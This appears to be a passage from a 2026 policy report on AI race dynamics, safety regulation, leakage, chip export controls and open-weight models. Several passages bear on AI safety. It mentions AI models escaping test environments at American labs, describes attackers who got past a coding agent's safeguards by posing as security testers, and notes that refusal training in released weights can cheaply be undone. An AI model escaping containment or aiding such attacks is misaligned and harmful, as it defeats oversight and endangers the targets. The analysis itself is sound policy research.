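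Whether a national floor helps or harms therefore depends on the size of the lead and on whether the leader would have been careful anyway. American labs lead Chinese ones by seven months on average, but there is no obvious way to convert that lead into a number on this scale. The escapes of the summer of 2026 happened at leading American companies, which suggests that a lead over China does not by itself make a developer careful.

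One likely reason is that the American companies are also racing each other. Suppose A has two developers, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.95, and B's developer again has 0.7. With the same enmity as before, the leader's safety falls to 0.05 ÷ 3/7, or about 0.12, which makes the risk 88 percent. A national safety floor of just under 0.7 binds both of A's developers, keeps them ahead of B and lowers the risk to about 30 percent. A national law can therefore end the domestic part of a race even if it can't affect the foreign part, a point often missing from arguments about China.

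### Luck, and what rivals know

In the model so far, the higher score always wins. Research is rarely that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck into a race between two states. If k is a state's score (capability minus safety, as before), then

probability that A wins = e^(m·k_A) / (e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B)),

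where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is near zero, the race is close to a coin toss whatever the states do. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the model turns into the earlier one.

Luck changes the verdict on the floor. Take A at 1.0 with safety just under 0.7, and B at 0.7 with safety 0.4. Their scores are level, so each wins half the time and the risk is 45 percent. If A must raise its safety to 0.8 while B stays put, the risk falls to 41 percent when m is 1 and rises to 49 percent when m is 10. It hardly changes when m is 5. In an unpredictable race, a careful country loses only a little of its chance of winning, and the world gains more from its care than it loses from B's better odds. (In the full model both states would also adjust, and would be more careful to begin with when m is low.)

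Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states know at most their own capability, unless the risk is zero to begin with. If states also know their rival's capability, the researchers prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in an extremely random one. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, the American and British governments thought a bomb was within reach, and spending increasingly favored speed over safety.

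Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, while one that learns it is close may cut corners on safety. In the paper's main simulation, openness is safer until m reaches about 6, and secrecy is safer after that. Secrecy failed in the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Laws that make companies publish what their models can do could also make a race safer or more dangerous, because foreign rivals read those documents too.

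Two further results are discouraging for a careful country. First, if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for example by running its own dangerous tests, both states take fewer precautions because each controls less of the total risk. This case is probably closer to AI, where several companies run frontier models at once. Second, a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disasters will still take fewer precautions when its rival cares less.

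### When a country that is behind takes the gamble

In these models, a single move decides the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two states that decide each period whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing gives −e, and winning gives 0.

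According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race is the most dangerous kind if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then holds off deploying unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it does not understand while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. The outcome depends roughly on the level of hostility multiplied by the chance that the laggard's current technology works. When this product is very small, neither state deploys until the technology is safe. In a middle range a tie is riskier than a gap, and above a certain threshold a gap is riskier. The proof covers only some parameter values, though simulations extend it to many others.

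A strict rule that costs the leader some of its lead could therefore calm a frustrated rival or prompt a passive one to compete. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this as advice to manage the gap between great powers. They would prefer to reduce hostility, because doing so never raises the risk in their model.

In the model, small safety improvements can also raise the overall risk by making a dangerous technology just safe enough to use. In one example with low enmity, the laggard stays out when deploying the most powerful version carries an 18 percent chance of disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 percent, the laggard joins in, both states deploy whatever they have, and the overall risk goes up. Large safety improvements are still worth making.

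### When regulation overreaches

Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, asked when a regulator should step in at all. A careful developer in their model pays a cost every round. A reckless one pays nothing and moves v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers copy whoever is doing better. For two developers and a large prize that one of them can win soon, the outcome depends on p:

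| Probability of disaster, p | What developers end up doing | What would serve them best as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/v | Racing | Racing |
| Between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v) | Racing | Taking care |
| Above 1 − 1/(3v) | Taking care | Taking care |

If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, regulation is useful when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range it is unnecessary, because developers are already frightened enough to be careful. Below it, regulation overreaches by forbidding risk-taking that would be beneficial on average. When the prize is far away, the model includes some cases where a regulator should encourage more risk.

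The 33 percent line would be a very poor guide to pandemics, because the calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses, and nearly all the victims of a global catastrophe would be other people. If the model included them, the line would be far lower. The idea of a middle range still applies, since a rule does the most good where developers gain from taking a risk that is bad for everyone taken together.

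### A floor on the wrong company

A safety rule can also backfire inside a single country. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies in a supply chain. A general-purpose developer builds a model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist, such as a firm that sells medical software, then adapts the model and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product.

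Suppose a developer and a specialist split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company earns 3. Now the government requires a safety of at least 1.6, but only from the specialist. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must still meet the requirement and makes a small profit even if it does so alone. The developer's profit rises to 3.2, the specialist's falls to 0.64, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

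In the full model, the companies bargain over the split in advance, and Laufer and colleagues find that the effect persists across a wide range of settings. It occurs only when the floor is weak and applies to the specialist alone. When the regulator sets suitable floors for both companies, safety improves and both can end up better off, because each can count on the other to do its share.

The paper studies companies rather than countries, but its findings are a concern for states that depend on foreign models. These states can regulate a model's users more easily than its developer. If they regulate only the users, and do so weakly, the developer has a reason to leave safety to the users.

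### The case for dropping safety rules

Many politicians and companies draw a blunter conclusion from the idea of a race. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies three assumptions behind it. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

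1. The country that leads in frontier AI gains a security advantage, and even a short lead could be decisive if progress is fast.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to lose that lead.
3. The security gained by leading is worth more than the safety given up.
4. Therefore a country should drop or postpone safety rules until its lead is secure.

**Whether a lead lasts.** Abiri responds to the first premise by arguing that leads in AI disappear within months. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Ideas spread through open models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. On this view, a country that forgoes strict rules to protect its lead gives up lasting protection for a temporary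 advantage.

The best answer is that these figures measure the wrong thing. A chatbot ranking records which answers users like, and users can like two models equally even if only one can run a cyber campaign. A few months could also matter enormously if AI begins to speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but accepts that such an "intelligence explosion" could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly.

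Abiri's objection also has the awkward consequence that delays matter more if leads are short. A safety rule that delays development by three months uses up nearly half of a seven-month lead, but only a twentieth of a five-year lead. So the more persuasive Abiri is about the first premise, the more the argument depends on the second.

**How much safety rules slow developers.** Abiri argues that good rules often speed an industry up, and has numbers from several:

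- The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.
- Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorise new products by 40 percent for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme.
- IBM reported that common standards for tracking data reduced the time it spent clearing outside data for use in AI by 58 percent.

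These are real improvements, but the first two are improvements over slower regulation. A defender of the second premise wants to compare regulation with none, and a ten-month review still takes longer than no review. The IBM figure covers data paperwork, a small part of making a frontier model safe. Abiri also concedes that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

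The closest evidence comes from China. Baidu waited roughly six months to release Ernie Bot while regulators completed a security assessment, and Chinese media blamed the new rules for the delay. The delay was not trivial, since six months is nearly the whole average gap between the two countries. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once companies had standard paperwork to file.

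A rule that delays a model's release does not stop the company from training its next model while officials review the last one. In models of AI races, safety measures slow a company only when they take time, staff or computing power away from building the next system, or make that system worse. The laws now in force do little of this, because most of their duties are tied to release. Late release reduces revenue and testing takes up skilled staff, but neither effect looks large enough to make a company lose a race.

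By contrast, a law that made developers wait for a safety check before using their newest models internally for research would directly slow the development of the next model. It would also be one of the few rules that could stop a model from escaping during testing. The second premise is therefore a weak objection to existing law, but a much stronger one to the kind of law that would do most to prevent loss of control.

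Testing the third premise, that leading makes a country safer, requires weighing the gains from leading against the other effects of a race. Abiri describes the dangers of AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks now, AI help with biological weapons within a few years, and perhaps uncontrolled AI systems later. In each case, a government that abandons its safeguards also gives up tools it would need to protect itself, such as model testing, screening of DNA orders and legal liability.

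Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of an AI race by who loses. A rival may overtake the country that started the race. The race may lead to war, because each side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage and neither can measure the other's AI power as it once counted missiles. Or both sides may lose control of the technology. The argument for dropping safety rules is based on the first danger, but dropping them speeds up the race and makes the other two worse.

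The most serious defender of this view is probably Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race for the sake of safety. He says a country with "a healthy lead" can use part of it to pause and make its systems safe, and can then negotiate from strength. The formula s = Δ/e partly supports this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead.

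Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan needs China to accept defeat without starting a preventive war, and needs an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants this. The need for a willing government seems the more damaging objection. A lead gives a country time to be cautious, but someone still has to choose caution, and a government that has dropped its safety rules to win has given up the usual means of making companies slow down afterwards. Aschenbrenner's argument better supports minimum safety rules that the leader can follow without losing its lead than having no minimum at all.

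Fear of the rival can still outweigh these arguments for restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the race models, this is an enmity of 1 or more. At that level the arguments for restraint are much weaker, because officials would see the rival's victory as a catastrophe too. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse values above 1.

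It is unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has loosened some controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government in an all-out race. They cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims that China is sprinting almost entirely to American sources. The evidence is mixed, though, because Abiri documents Chinese officials describing AI as a contest between great powers. But belief alone can start a race, because if American officials drop safety rules thinking that China is sprinting, China may decide that it has to.

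Rendall and colleagues suggest that the two countries could work together on safety research even if they agree on nothing else, so that whichever builds the system first knows how to keep it under control. However, in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a small advance in safety may tempt fairly friendly rivals to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, though it helps when the rivals are bitter enemies, who would probably deploy the system anyway.

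## Whether developers move, delay, or comply everywhere

In the race models, a developer stays where it is and obeys its own country's rules. A real company that dislikes a new rule can instead move the regulated work to another country, keep its product out of the strict market for a few weeks or permanently, or restructure its work so that the wording of the rule no longer covers it. It can also follow the rule everywhere, which makes sense when one product for the whole world is cheaper than several. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, because EU rules have often spread that way.

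Moving and restructuring are both forms of regulatory arbitrage, arranging where or how to do something so that lighter rules apply. All four responses have very different effects on catastrophic risk, but people who complain about overregulation tend to lump them together.

| Response | Risk from training and internal use | Risk of misuse after release |
|---|---|---|
| Move the work | May rise or fall, depending on how carefully the company works in the new country | Little change if the same customers can still buy the model |
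| Withhold the product | No change | Slightly lower at most, because attackers elsewhere still have the model |
| Restructure around the wording | No reduction | No reduction |
| Comply worldwide | Falls everywhere, if the rule covers these stages | Falls everywhere, if the rule covers misuse |

By the time a company decides to withhold a model from Europe, it has already trained the model and probably started using it internally. Delaney writes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. If a European rule only leads companies to withhold models from Europe, it does nothing to stop a model from escaping a test environment in California. The EU also loses influence over a withheld model, because its requirements that developers test models and report incidents apply mainly to models on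 its market.

### How much leakage cancels a rule

Leakage is the share of a regulated activity that moves to less regulated places because of the regulation. Call this share λ. Suppose that a rule reduces the risk from each unit of frontier development from a to a′, and that the same work in a less regulated country carries a higher risk, b. The average risk after the rule is then

(1 − λ)a′ + λb,

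which is lower than the original risk, a, only if

λ < (a − a′) / (b − a′).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule halves the risk at home from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that the risk in the other country is 4 percent. The rule breaks even if about 14 percent of development moves there (0.5 ÷ 3.5). The average risk falls to 0.85 percent if a tenth moves, but rises to 1.2 percent if a fifth moves, which is worse than having no rule.

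The next table gives the break-even share for other rules and destinations, again starting from a risk of 1 percent.

| Risk at home under the rule | Other country's risk is 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 100% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 47% | 23% | 9% |

A little leakage is enough to make a weak rule backfire, because the rule reduces risk so little at the companies that stay. A strict rule can still reduce total risk with more leakage, but never with more than a/b. Even a rule that made domestic development perfectly safe would backfire if more than a quarter of the work moved to the country with a 4 percent risk. Strict rules probably also cause more leakage, so the table does not show that stricter is always better.

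The formula assumes that total development stays the same, that the risks are small enough to add together, and that a disaster is equally bad wherever it starts. Its most doubtful assumption is that a company takes on the risk level of the country it moves to. The 4 percent might reflect careless local companies more than lax local laws. A careful company that moved there and kept its old habits would still have a risk of 1 percent, and then no amount of leakage could make the rule increase total risk.

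Frontier development is also too concentrated to relocate one percent at a time. Suppose five equally large companies do all of it. If one leaves, 20 percent of development moves with it, which is past the break-even point in the first example.

Restructuring cannot backfire in this way, because a company that escapes the wording of a rule keeps its old risk, a, and the average ends up between a′ and a. It can still do harm, because the public and the regulator may believe the rule is working.

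### What moved in finance

Frontier AI has too few companies and too short a history of regulation to give a good estimate of λ. Finance has many more companies and a much longer history of regulation.

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that tokens sold by a venture called the DAO were securities. This implied that American securities law applied to many other initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens. Europe had no comparable crackdown that year. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) counted monthly offerings in eight regions from 2014 to 2021. Europe had averaged 2.6 offerings a month before the announcement. Afterwards, it gained about 14 a month relative to other regions.

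The result holds up under several checks. In the same test on each of the other regions, the largest increase was 4.4 a month, in Asia. Excluding six popular hubs, including Switzerland and Malta, reduces Europe's gain to between five and six a month.

The shift looks smaller as a share of the market. By the study's counts, Europe had 43 percent of the world's offerings before the announcement and 50 percent afterwards. North America's count, if anything, rose slightly relative to other regions, which would be odd if Europe had grown mainly because American ventures left. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to prove that the announcement caused the shift, and they warn that their data may show where a venture was registered rather than where its staff worked.

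A token sale is also very easy to move to another country, since it needs little more than a website and a legal entity. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres and hundreds of specialists with homes and families, so it would probably be much slower to leave.

Banks are a closer comparison, because they too are large and cannot easily leave. In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (2013), Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell found that banks facing tighter rules at home tended to take more risk in their lending abroad. An AI company could similarly keep its headquarters where it is and run its riskier experiments through a foreign subsidiary. This would be harder to notice than a move, since the company would have no reason to announce it.

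### Whether frontier developers have moved

Warnings about relocation are mostly predictions. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* says that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to laxer countries. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, suggest that American deregulation may attract companies from elsewhere. Neither source names a company that has moved for these reasons.

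Current law will probably lead few developers to move. The EU has the strictest rules, but little frontier development happens there, and a company that left would still have to follow the AI Act to sell in Europe. Most development happens in the United States, which has no binding federal law on frontier AI. Complying with California's law is much cheaper than moving, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based there almost a year after it took effect.

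None of this shows that developers would stay put under a strict licensing system for training. No producer state has tried one.

### Training abroad on rented chips

Developers have moved their training to avoid a different kind of rule, export controls on chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years the ban did not clearly cover renting the same chips in a third country. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. According to Asia Times, which retold the story, they rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law.

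By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, usually in data centres leased from non-Chinese owners, according to the Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Offshore training had grown steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. The Biden administration had written the AI Diffusion Rule to close this gap, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

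DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and was working closely with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Other companies still had to customise models for Chinese clients at home, because China does not let its tech companies send private data abroad.

Foreign subsidiaries offered another possible way around the rules. Quartz (2026) described the concern that Chinese companies might have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, said that its licence requirement covered such subsidiaries wherever they were. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes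 the confusion about this requirement to the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

Renting chips remained legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented them, after a model called Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Kimi's developer, the Beijing company Moonshot, was still looking for more chips in November. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described its approaches to cloud companies in Europe. Moonshot mainly wanted to run existing models there but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

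Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents behind that report (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If the report is right, someone probably broke the export rules to get the chips into China, whereas renting in Malaysia only went around them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

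Washington then tried to close the gap. BIS (2026) said that its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
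- Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly what 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked to work as one.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

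Commerce also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Chinese companies reacted to the new US chip rule within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also reported that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had delayed its GLM-5.5 model, planned for November. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation,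 which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule could push the release into 2027.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate the damage. But scrapping a $150 million deal is fairly strong evidence that the rule changed what at least one company could do.

Chinese companies could easily use offshore chips because only the computing had to move, and the company and most of its staff and customers could stay in China. A safety rule based on where the chips were would be just as easy to avoid. The November rule instead depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a company would have to change its ownership to escape it. A developer could still split its work by renting just under the limit in several unlinked data centres, which would be good enough for running models or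 small experiments but awkward for one very large training run.

If the United States ever adopted strict safety rules of its own, it could use similar powers to refuse chips to foreign data centres that host developers who left to avoid those rules. The current text is not designed for this. It exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for the five countries, subject to reporting, so an American developer could still move a training run to Malaysia.

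### Staying put and avoiding the wording

A company can also escape a rule without moving anything important. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. The company complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and gains some benefit, such as lower costs. They looked for loopholes in the EU's AI Act and sorted them by the part of the law that a company might exploit.

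| Part of the law | Possible tactic under the AI Act | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Run the AI outside the EU and have a person there use its output to make decisions about Europeans | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Exemptions | Present commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" |
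| Categories | Sell a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, to avoid the stricter duties for high-risk uses | Chrysler designed a car that counted as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules |

Most of this is informed speculation. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoision of the AI Act when they wrote, so they rely on examples involving whales and light trucks. The drafters of the Act also anticipated some of these tactics, and wrote in an introductory clause that it should apply to foreign providers who intend people in the EU to use their systems' output.

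Several of the tactics are also more useful to a small software company than to a frontier developer. The open-source exemption does not cover models that the EU considers a systemic risk. The cost of compliance gives a frontier developer little reason to avoid the law. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Such a company has more to gain from avoiding delay and disclosure than from saving that money.

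The research exemption matters most for catastrophic risk because it may leave a dangerous model unregulated during testing. Yew and colleagues worry that a company could move work into research, knowing that some of the results will end up in its products. A company might also keep a powerful model classified as research for a year while its staff used it every day.

A developer that wanted to stay below a compute threshold could also engineer a smaller model to match larger ones. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Nothing suggests that Z.AI did this to avoid regulation, and it had good reason to save on chips.

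### Late or missing in Europe

The evidence on withholding is much better. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers counted the models that became available in the EU or UK later than in the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

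| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days (Claude 3 Opus, web version only) | None |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases in total. This total seems to include a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11 percent and 7 percent of 375 add up to about 67. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

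Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers.

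The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A regulator may therefore be able to prevent many delays without weakening the law, by telling companies sooner what it expects.

Delays and non-releases have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, companies made every publicly released model available in both markets, although they offered a few specialised models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access, partly because of the June export directive.

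John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, wants European officials to consider the risk of delays, and to judge it correctly, when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). This is sensible advice about the harm to European businesses and consumers, but most of these delays hardly matter for catastrophic risk. Someone planning an attack could use the model in another country, and European software developers could already use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's programming interface during the 71-day wait for its release.

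Withholding a new model from Europe could even make Europe less safe. If the model is very good at finding flaws in software, European hospitals and power companies need it to find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

### When one product is cheaper than two

Delay is also expensive for developers. Dean Ball, an American policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), points out that companies earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argues that today's huge investment in data centres only makes sense if companies can sell to almost the whole world. Ball was criticising American restrictions on releases, but his argument implies that developers cannot easily give up a market as large as the EU, which gives the EU bargaining power.

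Whether this power reaches beyond Europe depends on how much it costs to treat Europeans differently. Let P be a company's profit in the strict market and H the cost of meeting the rule there. Extending the same standard to the rest of the world costs a further E, including any lost sales, and keeping a separate version costs F. The company does best by complying everywhere if

E < F and H + E < P.

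Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strict market is worth $3 billion a year in profit before compliance, that compliance there costs $200 million, and that a separate version costs $300 million. If applying the rule elsewhere costs $100 million, the company will comply worldwide. If customers elsewhere dislike the result so much that the cost is $1 billion, it will sell two versions. If applying the rule elsewhere and making a separate version would each cost more than the $2.8 billion left after compliance, it will leave the strict market.

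For AI, these costs depend on the stage a rule covers. Training a second frontier model only for Europe would be prohibitively expensive, and a company that tests a model for help with biological weapons need not repeat the test for each country. Rules on security and pre-release testing should therefore spread easily. Delaney proposes a single reporting standard for internal use that would fit the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice, which suggests that one set of procedures could satisfy all three.

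Rules about how people use a model will probably spread much less to other countries. A company can usually tell which country a customer is in, so it can require identity checks or block certain answers only in that country. A European rule of this kind may protect Europeans from a local fraudster, but it does little to stop someone on another continent from using the model to develop a pathogen.

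Data protection rules do not fit neatly into either group. A ban on training with certain personal data affects the model itself, so a separate version is expensive, but removing the data worldwide might make the model worse for everyone. Waiting for the regulator to clarify the law is often cheaper than either, since the developer loses only a few weeks or months of European sales. This may be why GovAI found so many delays related to data protection. It may also help explain Meta's high rate of delays, since Meta gave away many of its models and so lost little revenue by waiting.

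Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU will set the world's AI rules in the near future. They accept that EU rules have changed other products worldwide, as when Apple switched to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU required them. But they point out that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe, and that governments now treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules for what they care about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where the economic benefits are clear.

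This forecast seems right for rules about data and content, on which China, the EU and the United States want different things. It is less convincing for rules about testing and security, because these cost little to extend and no major government wants foreign spies or terrorists to get hold of a dangerous model. The GovAI data cannot confirm or refute the forecast, because a model that reached Europe on time might have met European standards everywhere or only in Europe.

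Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. Companies will exploit differences between countries' rules, but governments that extend their own rules abroad to prevent this split the world into separate markets with separate technology. The November chip rule is an example. When Chinese developers rented American chips in Malaysia, Washington could have set safety conditions for access, but it has now begun to cut them off instead. Neither measure would affect a developer that trains at home on Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek is preparing to do.

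## Models anyone can download

Some developers have no need to move, delay or restructure, because they publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to copy. The law of the developer's home country still binds the developer, but it does not bind everyone who has a copy. Those people are subject to the laws of the countries they live in, which authorities can enforce only if they know how the model is being used.

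### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group had got past the safeguards by presenting the attack as security testing, but Anthropic could still see its activity. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no developer would have been monitoring how it used the model.

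The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release a model's weights lose monitoring, filters on dangerous requests and bans on abusive users, because these all depend on controlling access. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but people who have the weights can often reverse it. Reversing it for one leading Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a 2026 joint report from the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee.

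Public downloads limit even the EU's strong powers. Its AI Office can order a provider to recall a model. The provider can then take down the download page but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. Chinese law binds Z.AI and Moonshot in Beijing but not someone running their models in São Paulo. Licences do not help much either, because a listed company will probably read the terms but a criminal has no reason to. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under the very permissive MIT licence, and Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.

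Governments keep some control through hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most users have to rent servers, and a government could require server rental companies to check their customers. But GLM-5.3 is only about a ninth as large, and this kind of control will weaken further as small models improve.

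The best time to regulate an open-weight model is therefore before its developer publishes it, and only the developer's own government can reliably do that. For the strongest open models of 2026, that has usually been the Chinese government.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The study used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

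| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was well behind these models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, which averaged 11 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

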